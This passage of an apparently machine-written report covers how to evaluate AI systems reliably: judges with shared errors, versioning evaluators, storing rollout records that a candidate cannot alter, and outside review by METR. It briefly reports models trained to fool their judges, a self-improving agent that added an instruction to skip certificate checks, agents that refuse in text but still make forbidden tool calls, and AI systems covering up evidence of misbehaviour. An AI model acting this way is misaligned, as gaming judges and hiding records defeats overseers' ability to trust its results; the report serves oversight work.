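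Chen and colleagues add three propositions about what a final score can establish. The first concerns gains that arise by chance. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps any change that beats the current score. If the scoring errors are independent, the loop will accept about four changes on average, and the reported gain will average 2.5 times the standard deviation of the error. On a test with 1,000 episodes, 8% of them harmful, that is an apparent improvement of about two percentage points. In practice, scoring errors are correlated when all versions face the same tasks, which usually makes the effect smaller. On fresh tasks with an unbiased grader, the average gain would be zero.

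*Third Eye* (Dutta, Sneha and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in language models that trained on their own corrected answers. Using the same questions to choose the best of three updated versions and to report its score overstated the gain by 2.09 points. With only one updated version, there was no overstatement.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a self-improvement loop reuses one test for a long time. Such a loop tests many times and can pick candidates that scored well by luck. It also bases later proposals on earlier results, so the proposals gradually adapt to that test. Standard statistical corrections account for the repeated testing and the lucky picks, but not for this adaptation.

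Sun and colleagues had a language model propose up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land. Each run lasted 200 rounds, and they used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check whether each accepted change was a real improvement. Under existing methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not. With their method, REUSE, no accepted change failed this check in 30 runs at either of two test sizes.

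In REUSE, the proposing model receives only the information about which change was accepted, if any, not the scores. The test can therefore influence later proposals only through the sequence of decisions, and the method sets its standard of proof high enough to cover every possible sequence. At round 10, after two acceptances, there are 36 ways to place those acceptances among the nine earlier rounds and 64 ways to choose the accepted changes, for a total of 2,304 sequences. Keeping the overall error rate to 5% requires each comparison at that point to have an error probability of no more than about two in a billion.

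REUSE's practical benefit was modest in this experiment. The simplest method accepted many false improvements, but these were mostly harmless, and it finished 7.04 points above the starting program on the smaller test, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. False acceptances matter more when someone treats a long list of accepted safety improvements as evidence. REUSE also protects only against overfitting and chance. Its guarantee covers the average score the evaluator would give on new tasks, so if the evaluator prefers apologetic wording, REUSE can certify a change as an improvement when it only makes the system more apologetic.

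Another of Chen and colleagues' propositions concerns claims that the improvement procedure itself has got better. Suppose any procedure gains 0.1 when it starts from system A and 0.8 when it starts from system B. A study that runs the old procedure on A and the new one on B will report an advantage of 0.7 for the new procedure, but all of it comes from the starting systems. Repeating these runs won't reveal the mistake, just as more episodes can't fill in the two missing cells of a before-and-after table. Of 26 studies that claimed a better procedure, only 4 ran the old and new procedures from the same starting points with equal budgets.

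### Whether a different judge restores independence

The remaining proposition is about judges that share errors. Let b be the bias of the loop's own judge in favour of a given system, and let λ be the degree to which an outside judge shares that bias. Then, on average,

measured gain = true gain + λ · (b of the final system − b of the first system).

If the outside judge's errors are unrelated to those of the loop's judge, λ is 0 and the measured gain is right on average. If both are the same judge used in the same way, λ is 1. The usual advice is to use a judge from another company, on the assumption that different training produces different mistakes. The objection is that language models learn from much the same text, and often from one another's outputs, so λ may be well above 0.

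Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the assumption with nine models from seven families. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

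9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as its best single member (71.8%). Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies helped very little, since the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

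Many of these items are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. Ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth four to six independent votes on similar tasks.

These were existing sentences that nobody had optimised to fool a judge. Zhou's experiment covers the harder case, because Zhou also showed the trained model's wrong answers to judges that had played no part in its training:

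| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judge (Qwen3, 4 billion parameters) | 65% | 91% |
| Larger Qwen3 (14 billion) | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 57% |

The outside judges shared between about a third and three-quarters of the increase, which gives a rough idea of λ. Using a different judge therefore helped, and Llama helped most, but none was independent. A panel that accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Gemma and Llama judges all did still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Training with such a panel as the signal taught the model to satisfy all three judges at once, and a fourth judge that had no role in the training went from accepting 56% of the model's wrong answers to 85%.

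Changing the judge's procedure worked far better than changing the judge. Zhou required the original small model to write down its own solution before comparing it with the answer under review. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 1%, compared with 72% when the instructions only told it to recompute the result. This works only if the judge can solve the problem itself. On programming tasks, the smallest judge became less reliable because most of its own solutions were wrong.

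It also needs a question that the judge can answer definitely. "Did the assistant send the supplier list outside the company?" has a definite answer that a program can check, but "Was this advice to a distressed user harmful?" often doesn't. For questions like the second, Chen and colleagues recommend comparing the judge with an expert panel or a fixed set of labelled examples, using outputs produced after the optimisation.

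## Evaluator versions and what they must record

Comparing a judge with an expert panel, or with last year's judge, requires knowing which judge produced which scores. Published results often omit even simpler details. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 200,000 results in 31 formats. Averaged over the formats, only 27% of results included the name of the service that ran the tested model, and only 23% included the model's temperature setting.

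An evaluator version is a record of everything that can change a score while the model's behaviour stays the same. An item belongs in the evaluator version if changing it could alter the score of an existing rollout record. Items that could only alter what future records contain are test conditions.

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Judge: exact weights, or dated snapshot and the service that supplied it | Nobody can tell whether two scores came from the same judge |
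| Full text of the prompt and rubric | A reworded rule looks like a change in the candidate |
| What the judge sees: which part of the record, how many items and rules per call | Scores based on the closing message end up next to scores based on the whole log |
| Decoding settings: temperature, reasoning effort, length limit, number of repeats | Verdicts become noisier, or replies stop before the verdict |
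| Parser and fallback rule | Unreadable replies turn into passes, failures or gaps |
| Scoring code, with its commit (the identifier of one exact state of the code) | A bug fix moves scores and nobody can find the line responsible |
| Aggregation rule: cut-off, weights, averaging | The same verdicts give a different rate |
| Treatment of failed runs | A candidate that crashes more often looks safer or more dangerous |

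A description can't replace the full text of a prompt. Li's ordinary grading prompt began "You are a strict evaluator", and the harsher version also told the judge to be strict, so the description "strict prompt" would fit both. Li's software stores each prompt under a version label and stops with an error if someone asks for a label it doesn't have.

The parser is the code that extracts a verdict from the judge's reply, and the fallback rule decides what happens when it can't. *SaaSBench* (2026), a test of agents that build business software, drops such items from the score. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives them a random verdict and keeps them in the total. Suppose a safety judge reads 1,000 records, gives unreadable replies for 60, and marks 47 of the other 940 unsafe. The unsafe rate is 5.0% if the tester drops the 60, about 7.7% if they get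 random verdicts, and 4.7% if they count as safe. Random verdicts are reasonable in a study of how accurate judges are, because a judge that can't answer in the required format then scores no better than guessing on those items. In a safety test they add false alarms, so switching to a judge with fewer unreadable replies would make the candidate look safer.

### Test conditions belong in a separate log

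The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for outside testers. The guide recommends always using the same rubrics and graders for every system in a comparison. Testers may prompt and run the systems differently if they want to find out the most each one can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. The guide mainly covers capability tests, but the same distinction applies to safety tests.

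The log of test conditions should therefore contain:

- the tasks, with the version of the dataset;
- the system prompt, tools, step limit and time limit;
- the tested model's version, provider, temperature and reasoning effort;
- whether safeguards were on, and whether the model had internet access;
- the starting state of the environment and the random seeds.

For robots, Jiang adds the simulator version. The processor can also matter, since Jiang could reproduce recorded runs exactly only on the same type of processor.

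Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example with illustrative numbers. (Inspect Evals is a public collection of more than 200 tests for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software.) GPT-4o produces valid entries for 90.9% of a set of machine-learning competitions. The tester then upgrades the software and gets 95.5% for GPT-5, but the upgrade also raised the time limit to six minutes. When rerun with the new limit, GPT-4o gets 92.0%. All these differences are within the noise. Rescoring the old records could not have produced the 92.0% figure, because those runs ended under the old limit.

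### When a change breaks comparability

Programmers usually number software in three parts, such as 2.4.1, and raise the last part for a bug fix. The International Network recommends this scheme for evaluations. The version number identifies the code that produced a result, but a small change in the number doesn't guarantee that scores will stay close to what they were, as shown by the VLA-Arena revision that its developers labelled non-breaking.

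Inspect Evals avoids the problem by numbering its software package and its tests separately. Its *Versioning and Changelog Policy* treats a repaired scorer as a minor fix to the package, while its *Task Versioning* gives every test a label such as 3-A. The number goes up whenever a change could make results incomparable, including a bug fix that affects them, and the letter changes when users have to call the test differently. This is a sound default, but applied strictly, it ends a series of comparisons even when somebody only corrects a comma in a rubric. The label also can't reflect a change that a provider makes to a hosted judge.

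A tester can keep the default but make an exception when measurements show that a change has little effect on the results. Before looking at any scores, the tester picks a margin, for example half a percentage point, and a fixed set of records from at least two earlier systems. Both evaluator versions then score the whole set. The change counts as non-breaking only if each system's rate and the gap between any two systems move by less than the margin, and the systems stay in the same order. Systems closer together than the margin count as tied. The gap needs its own check because two rates could each move by 0.4 points in opposite directions, which would change the gap by 0.8 points.

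The confidence interval for each movement must also fit inside the margin. Otherwise a tester could pass any change by using too few records. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compares rubric versions with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the outputs whose verdict changed and checks whether more of them went one way than chance would explain. The test is good for detecting a shift, but failing to detect one doesn't establish that scores are stable. Suppose 20 of 1,000 verdicts change, ten in each direction. The test detects no shift, but the 90% interval for the shift is about ±0.7 points, too wide for a margin of half a point. At that rate of changed verdicts, the tester needs about 2,200 records per system.

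Two evaluator versions that pass the test may still disagree about behaviour that only the candidate shows, because the fixed set contains only behaviour that earlier systems produced. The tester should repeat the check on the candidate's records before relying on the label.

### One version card, before and after an edit

An evaluator version card like those Jiang recommends might look like this. It covers an invented refusal test, which measures how often an assistant gives usable help with harmful requests. The only change from the previous version is one new sentence in the rubric.

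| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Open model, 27 billion parameters, weights hash 41d0… | Same |
| Serving software | Release 2.3, 16-bit weights | Same |
| Judge sees | Request and full response, one pair per call | Same |
| Rubric | "Unsafe if the response gives usable help." | Adds: "An opening refusal does not make later help safe." |
| Hash of prompt and rubric | 7be1… | c904… |
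| Decoding | Temperature 0, three repeats, majority verdict | Same |
| Unreadable reply | One retry, then a human grader | Same |
| Scoring code | Commit a83f… | Same |
| Rate | Unsafe responses ÷ all completed responses | Same |
| Failed runs | Rerun once, then leave out and report the number | Same |
| Assistant A, 2,000 stored responses | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| Assistant B, 2,000 stored responses | 7.2% | 9.1% |
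| Status | | Breaking (margin 0.5 points) |
| Approval | 9 January | 3 March; first candidate run 10 March |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. The rubric's editor might have called the addition a clarification, since the old wording arguably covered the new case already. But assistant B often refuses in its first sentence and then answers anyway, and the version 3 judge passed many of those responses. B's rate rises by 1.9 points and A's by only 0.2, so a developer can't fairly compare a version 4 score for the candidate with a version 3 score for B.

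Version 3 and its results should stay on file even though version 4 is better. For example, nobody can edit a result in Batzner and colleagues' database after the maintainers accept it, and corrections go in as separate entries. The database holds both of LLaMA-65B's conflicting MMLU scores, with the details that explain the difference.

### Why a pinned name is not enough

The tester in this example has the judge's weights. A tester who rents a judge from a provider can record only its name. Providers offer snapshots, which have dated names and are meant to stay the same. Choosing one is called pinning. In the GPT-4o case, scores changed under a dated name, though there were several possible causes.

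Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, provides better evidence. Models from five providers read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini varied the founder's name and university to audit the models for bias, but the task resembles a judge's because the model reads a text and returns a decision and a number. Facchini ran the study in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total.

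Of the four models tested in the first round, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name a year later. The prompts were identical to the byte. The extra money the model gave to founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a premium of 0.30 for French names disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects found a significant change (p = 0.005), although no single effect changed significantly under the strictest analysis. Five weeks later, the model showed no further detectable change.

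Facchini distinguishes two ways this can happen. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for instance its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the model's name comes to refer to a different model, or to none. For example, on 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, a change it announced in a changelog. If the model is a judge, either kind is evaluator drift. Facchini couldn't tell which kind had affected gpt-4.1, partly because the 2025 records don't include the model name that the service returned.

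The paper's wider theory, evidence anchoring, holds that how long an audit stays valid depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs of the baseline pitch, across every provider, so the general finding lasted even though the size of the preference changed. With DeepSeek's newer model, the gap in money among funded founders fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, but the gap in how often founders got funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. By the same logic, "language-model judges have biases of style" may hold for years, while "this judge agrees with human graders 93% of the time" describes one judge on one date. Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data, so the results illustrate it more than they test it.

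For hosted judges, Facchini recommends pinning a version, logging which model answered each request, and repeating the audit after a retirement notice or a changed system fingerprint. A change may not appear in the logs. Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 returned the same model name in September and October 2026, but its elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, though with one repeat per model this could be ordinary variation. Testers can also monitor the scores directly. Sunkavalli had every judge mark the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. Twelve essays would reveal only a large change, but marking them costs almost nothing.

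### Retired snapshots and open weights

A snapshot also has a limited life. Facchini compared the notice that providers say they give before retiring a generally available model with what they did:

| Provider | Stated notice | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for gpt-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet for the model in the study |
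| Together AI (host of DeepSeek) | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash |

None of the standard contracts guarantees a stable model. OpenAI will shut down the gpt-4.1 snapshot on 14 January 2027. After that, nobody can use it as a judge to score a new candidate, so one cell of the two-by-two table will stay empty permanently. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the lifetime of the company, but that doesn't by itself give customers a way to run them.

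Open weights avoid this problem because the tester can keep a copy and check its hash before each use. Zhang and Yang kept their open judges unchanged this way, and they warn that hosted snapshots are not guaranteed to stay the same. But the hash covers only the weights. Batzner and colleagues note that the same weights can give different results under different serving software, and the International Network lists compressed weights and faulty prompt templates among the causes of such differences. The tester therefore also has to preserve the software and, ideally, access to the same kind of hardware.

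Storing an old judge costs little. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and needs a large graphics processor only while scoring. The staff time to keep old software working on new machines costs more. An open judge may also be less accurate than the best hosted one. A team that prefers a hosted judge can still run a fixed open judge on the same records, so that at least one series of scores doesn't depend on a provider's schedule.

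### Who approves a change, and when

Gong and colleagues' principle that a change to an evaluator needs approval from an authority it can't modify also makes sense when people revise the evaluator. The team that built the candidate knows the test's faults best, so it should be free to propose corrections. Someone else should decide whether to accept them, ideally a person responsible for the test and not for the release date. That person needs the results of rescoring earlier systems, but not the candidate's scores.

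Setting the rule for replacing a judge in advance leaves less room for dispute. *ROSE* (2026), a metric that uses a judge to check database queries, replaces its judge only if the new one does better on all four measures of agreement with a fixed set of expert verdicts. Better agreement doesn't make old and new scores comparable, so *ROSE* also tags each score with the judge's name and release month, and keeps earlier scores under their old tags.

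The approval should come before anyone sees the candidate's results, because there are usually several defensible ways to write a rubric. Suppose four versions of the rubric are equally good, and their errors in measuring the candidate's rate are independent, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A team that sees all four results and picks the lowest will understate the rate by about one point on average, even if it can defend every word of that rubric. The International Network's guide calls it best practice to review and approve the experiments before the tester even gets access to the model.

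A date in a company's own file is weak proof of the order of events. Zhang and Yang hashed their settings, prompts and analysis code before each stage. A developer could likewise hash a version card and give the hash to an outside party. Outsiders could later confirm that the rubric hadn't changed, without the developer having to reveal it to the people training the candidate.

Some faults are found only after the results are in, and forbidding late corrections would leave known errors in the score. The approver can allow the correction, mark it as late, and have both the baseline and the candidate scored under both versions of the evaluator. Facchini handled a late change of analysis similarly. The plan for the final round specified one way of measuring the investments, Facchini later preferred another, and the paper reports both. Under the stricter statistical test, the elite premium appeared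 in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch with each measure.

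## Keeping the evidence so that it can be scored again

A developer who corrects a rubric after getting results has to score the baseline again with the corrected version. This requires a saved record of the baseline's behaviour, because the new score can't be calculated from the old one.

The old rate is a weighted total, Σ p₀(x)·J₀(x), where p₀(x) is the share of each kind of behaviour x and J₀(x) is the old grader's score for it. Rescoring with a new grader, J₁, requires each of those shares, and they can't be worked out from the old rate alone because many different mixes of behaviour add up to the same 8%.

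Suppose last year's evaluator for the office assistant searched the sent mail for the outside address and found a leak in 80 of 1,000 episodes. This year's version also looks for supplier lists copied to a public folder. From the stored 8%, the developer can infer only that the new version would find leaks in at least 8% of last year's episodes, which could mean 9% or 40%. If the developer also kept the rollout records, a program can search them for copied lists and recount the episodes with leaks.

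Keeping something in between a bare rate and a full record allows some later changes but not others:

| What the developer kept | Changes to the evaluator that the developer can apply later |
|---|---|
| The overall rate | None |
| A score for every episode, with crashes marked | A new cut-off or a new rule for crashes |
| Also the request and the closing message | Also a new judge or rubric that reads only these |
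| The full rollout record | Also checks on actions, tool results and the final state |

Jiang, for example, could rescore individual runs of π₀ and SmolVLA, but could only work out ranges for the published leaderboard entries, which did not include results for individual episodes.

### How fifty repositories treat failed runs

Masters and colleagues, who found no count of failed runs beside the headline score in any of 50 code repositories, also traced what happened to those runs. In April 2026 they fixed each repository at one exact state and followed the code from a failure to the reported number. In 31 cases the code dropped failed runs without a visible count. In 11 it turned them into ordinary scores, and in 9 it logged them somewhere away from the headline. (The total is 51 because one repository treats two groups of tests differently.)

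Some of these habits would destroy safety evidence. One recurring pattern discards the whole episode, including the completed steps, when a tool call produces an error. If an assistant leaked the supplier list in its third step and crashed in its ninth, no trace of the leak would remain. Another pattern assigns a fixed score when a judge's reply is unreadable, and that score looks the same as a real verdict. Even the best repositories had gaps. Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, reports errors by default, but a commonly used setting lets the run continue and omits them without counting them by type.

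Masters and colleagues chose repositories that compute publishable results, so the audit doesn't give a failure rate for all AI research.

They also list 37 discrepancies in which two codebases give different figures for the same case. Success rates differ by up to 24.6 percentage points, token counts by a factor of two and running times by a factor of 3.1. Stored records could reconcile only some of these. The 24.6-point gap, for example, comes from different prompt templates, which change the model's answers themselves.

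### What a rollout card contains

The proposed remedy is a rollout card, a bundle that a tester publishes with the score. It has four main parts:

- the rollout record, in a form that people can read without the software that produced it, with failures entered as events;
- the view, meaning the fields that the evaluator read;
- the reporting rule, meaning the procedure that turned those fields into a score, with its version;
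- the drops manifest, a list of what the score left out.

For the office assistant, the view might be the closing message alone, and the rule might be a particular judge with a cut-off of 6. The drops manifest would then list all tool calls as unread and 100 crashed episodes as excluded. From this list, readers would know that the published 5% could not include a leak the assistant did not mention in its closing message.

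Testers tend to forget what they left out, so Masters and colleagues automated part of the list. In ERGON, their open-source training software, a scoring script can open a record only through a reader that logs every field and row the script uses. The tester still has to declare consequences that the log can't show.

A card cannot stop a developer from publishing only the most flattering of five tests. Masters and colleagues accept this and claim only that cards let others trace a disagreement to the behaviour, the rule or the omissions.

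### Old runs under other rules

Masters and colleagues tested the idea on data that other teams had released. One release came from GAP, a safety test for agents that use tools, which labels an agent's written response and its tool calls separately. Of 4,855 samples whose text counted as safe, 1,002 (20.6%) contained forbidden tool calls. In 997 of those, the agent refused the harmful request in writing but still made a forbidden call.

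The direction of the result was no surprise, since the title of GAP's own paper includes "Text safety does not transfer to tool-call safety". But Masters and colleagues got the figure without running any models, which was possible only because the release included more than the written responses.

They then kept the outputs of several other tests fixed and changed only the rule for scoring them:

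| Test | What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | The code that runs the test and extracts the answer | 1.0 points |
| BrowseComp (web research) | The grader, among four | 4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Missing repairs count as failures, or drop out | The gap between two agents is 15.6 or 13.3 points |
| τ-bench (customer service with tools) | The check looks at the final database, or at the tool calls | 16.9 points, and two models swap places |
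| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | A pass means beating the median, or winning gold | 34.2% or 13.3% |

The largest shift, the 20.9 points on MLE-Bench, is the least worrying. Winning gold is harder than beating the median, and a reader who knows the definition won't confuse the two. The τ-bench result is more troubling because both checks are reasonable ways to decide whether an agent did its job, yet they rank GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in opposite orders.

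The SWE-bench case is a real example of the crash problem. Both agents used the same version of GPT-4o, but one submitted no repair for 50 of the 500 tasks, and the other submitted none for 4. Leaving those tasks out of the score therefore helps the first agent more.

Masters and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule matters more as tests become more complex. The table fits that view, but the rows are only loosely comparable because each changes a different kind of rule.

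### A store that the candidate cannot alter

Rescoring can only be as reliable as the records it uses. An evidence store is independent if the model being tested can't write to it, entries can be added but not changed or deleted, raw observations are stored separately from judgements, and someone other than the developer can read it.

Keeping the candidate out means recording its actions from outside. In the simulated office, the mail server should log each message, since an agent that writes its own log can leave things out. The ban has to cover any process that improves the candidate too, because a loop that can delete bad episodes can raise its score that way. A post of October 2026 listed in METR's *Updates* warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommends treating the tools that observe them as "security-critical infrastructure". (METR is a nonprofit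 that evaluates advanced AI models.)

AgentEvolver (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how software can enforce the rule that entries are only added. The system lets an agent revise its own tools, instructions and workflows while it works on a task, but the underlying language model stays fixed. The software archives the exact bytes of every version it admits and rejects any different content the agent later submits under the same version number. It records evaluations and decisions as new entries in the history, so a test result still refers to the component that the agent tested, even after further edits.

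AgentEvolver also separates observations from judgements. Its trace contains the requests sent to the model, the actions taken and the results returned. A separate plan records what the agent thinks it has finished, and an item marked complete doesn't count as proof that the work is acceptable. A safety test needs the same separation. If the store holds the note "assistant attempted data theft" instead of the text of the email, a later evaluator can only accept or reject the earlier judgement.

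But the agent that proposes a revision in AgentEvolver also judges it, so the archive is a good record of what the agent changed and why it kept the change, but weaker evidence that the change was an improvement. That evidence has to come from outside grading. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, the system solved 82.08% with revisions switched on and 79.07% without.

### Hashes, chains and signatures

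A hash of each record reveals any later edit, provided that the editor can't replace the hash as well. Chaining the hashes makes replacement harder. Each new hash covers the new record together with the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ).

If somebody edits record 400 of 1,000, h₄₀₀ changes and so does every hash after it. A developer who controls the whole store could still recompute all 601 hashes, so the developer should send the latest hash to an outside party every day. Changing an earlier record would then produce a mismatch with the hash that party holds. A digital signature also proves which machine or person made an entry, as long as the candidate has no access to the signing key.

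Software can also arrange hashes in a tree, in which each hash covers the two below it. An outsider who holds only the top hash can then check one record out of a thousand using about ten other hashes, without seeing the other 999 records. Hashes also help with redaction. The developer can remove a sensitive field but leave its hash in place, so that an authorised reader can later confirm what the field contained. A short field needs random padding before hashing, or anyone could find out whether it held "yes" or "no" by hashing both words.

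None of this shows that a record was accurate when the software wrote it, or that every episode produced one. To make missing records visible, the tester can register a list of episode numbers, such as 1 to 1,000, with an outside party before the test begins. Each number must end up with a record marked completed, crashed or skipped.

### Separate evidence for each stage

Developers use test results to find faults, to decide whether to accept a candidate, and to tell the public how it compares with the previous version. They shouldn't use the same records for all three purposes. In an experiment by Dutta and colleagues, using the same questions to choose among three updates and to report the result overstated the gain by about two points.

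A store can enforce the separation by labelling each record for development, acceptance or reporting when the episode runs, and afterwards allowing the label to change only towards development. Once the developers have read the failures in a reporting set and trained on them, those tasks permanently become development tasks, and the next public comparison needs fresh ones. In their case studies of AgentEvolver, Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish between comparisons made during development, later use of a component, and independent assessment on tasks held out from both.

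Development records are still worth keeping after release, because they can show where a fault came from. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both another agent and its own method of improvement. Researchers contaminated the benchmark with tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects. In response, the rewriting agent added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks they had not seen before, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

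An investigator with only the final test would find insecure code but no explanation for it. If they also had the archived versions and the development records, they could find the round in which the instruction first appeared and the tasks that prompted it.

### What rescoring cannot recover

Many safety tests are conversations in which a second model, the auditor, plays a user and tries to draw out bad behaviour. The auditor is part of the test conditions because its messages determine what the tested system responds to. Rescoring an old transcript updates the grading but keeps the old auditor's questions.

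Suppose the baseline behaved harmfully in 8% of conversations with last year's auditor, and the candidate does so in 8% of conversations with a new, more persistent auditor. The developer rescores the old transcripts with this year's judge, gets 8% again and reports no change. If the baseline would have behaved harmfully in 12% of conversations with the new auditor, the candidate is four percentage points better on that test.

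When the auditor has changed, the developer has to run the baseline with the new auditor or the candidate with the old one, so the archive should include the weights of both the baseline and the auditor. Sending the old auditor's saved messages to the candidate does not work, because once one of the candidate's replies differs from the baseline's, the messages that follow respond to something the candidate did not say. The same applies to simulated customers, as in τ-bench, and to tools whose results a language model generates.

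New tasks and longer time limits also require running the baseline again, since the old records don't show how it would have handled them.

Some evidence is also missing because the software did not capture it. GAP's release, for example, lacks the full environment behind each tool call, so nobody can use it to check what a forbidden call would have damaged. Transcripts also lack the model's internal activity. A developer with the weights can largely reconstruct it by running the stored text through the model again, but an outsider with only the transcript can't.

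### Privacy, hazards, cost and leakage

Full records are awkward to keep and harder to share because they may contain real customers' names and messages. Removing those can also remove what a later evaluator needs. For example, an evaluator checking for privacy violations can detect little in a record with every name blacked out. Rollout cards therefore indicate whether a release is complete, redacted, restricted to approved readers or reduced to a summary.

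Withholding hazardous records biases the measured failure rate downward, because the records most dangerous to publish are those in which the system failed the test. Suppose 80 of 1,000 records are harmful and the developer withholds 30 of them because they contain usable instructions for a weapon. An outsider who scores the other 970 finds 50 harmful records, a rate of 5.2% instead of 8%. The developer should at least publish the number of records withheld and the verdicts on them.

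Storing text is cheap. In MAESTRO, a public collection of runs by teams of agents, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens, or roughly 0.3 megabytes of text. A thousand such runs fit into about 0.3 gigabytes. Having a judge reread them all would take about 79 million tokens, or around $240 at an assumed price of $3 per million. Screenshots, video and copies of whole virtual machines take far more space, but rerunning the tests costs more too. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the total cost of evaluating the most advanced models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year.

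Published records can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then learn the tasks and the approved answers. Testers sometimes add a unique marker string so that developers can filter out these pages, but this works only if every developer does so. Within a company, records can reach the training data more directly. Masters and colleagues found pipelines that build training sets from the episodes an evaluator marked as successes, which carries the evaluator's mistakes into the next model. If that model is the candidate, the same evaluator will mark those mistakes as good behaviour. The training team should therefore have no access to acceptance and reporting records.

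### METR's access at Anthropic

Developers can't publish everything, so independent reading usually means that a few outsiders see the records on agreed terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so outside evaluators should examine it and publish their reasoned conclusions.

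According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

METR had less material for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned an Anthropic risk report of February 2026. The material included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Much of that is Anthropic's description of the evidence. The pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had broader access, which extended to the most capable internal models of Anthropic,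 Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Deeper access for outside reviewers can give the public a second assessment besides the company's own. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR drew on a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, on which Anthropic had taken a different view.

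The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the set categories that EconoTimes describes. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and include a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table serves as a partial drops manifest because it shows readers what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't score that evidence themselves.

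Both publications concern how far AI speeds up AI research. The terms would matter at least as much for a before-and-after safety score, which requires access to last year's records as well as this year's. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, that METR has too few staff, and that the two organisations are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It runs on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Revocability is the most serious of these objections for an evidence store, because a developer could end access just when a comparison turned out badly.

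An outside copy of the records would remove that danger, but the copy could be stolen or exposed. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May had tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection left exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. It already restricts access using six levels of confidentiality, described in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

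Access to records is also of little use if the developer chooses which ones evaluators see. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026) is a hostile account of METR's inquiry into an incident with OpenAI's agents. Ottenheimer says that the first two visits relied on 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, and that the full set arrived only on the third. Nobody can calculate a rate of harmful behaviour from the results of such a search, though it is a sensible way to start an investigation. A numbered list of all episodes, given to an outside party before the tests begin, would let visiting evaluators check that they have received the complete set.

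## Linking old scores to new ones

How well a developer can compare last year's model with this year's depends on what has survived. The less that survives, the more the developer has to assume:

| What the developer has | Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
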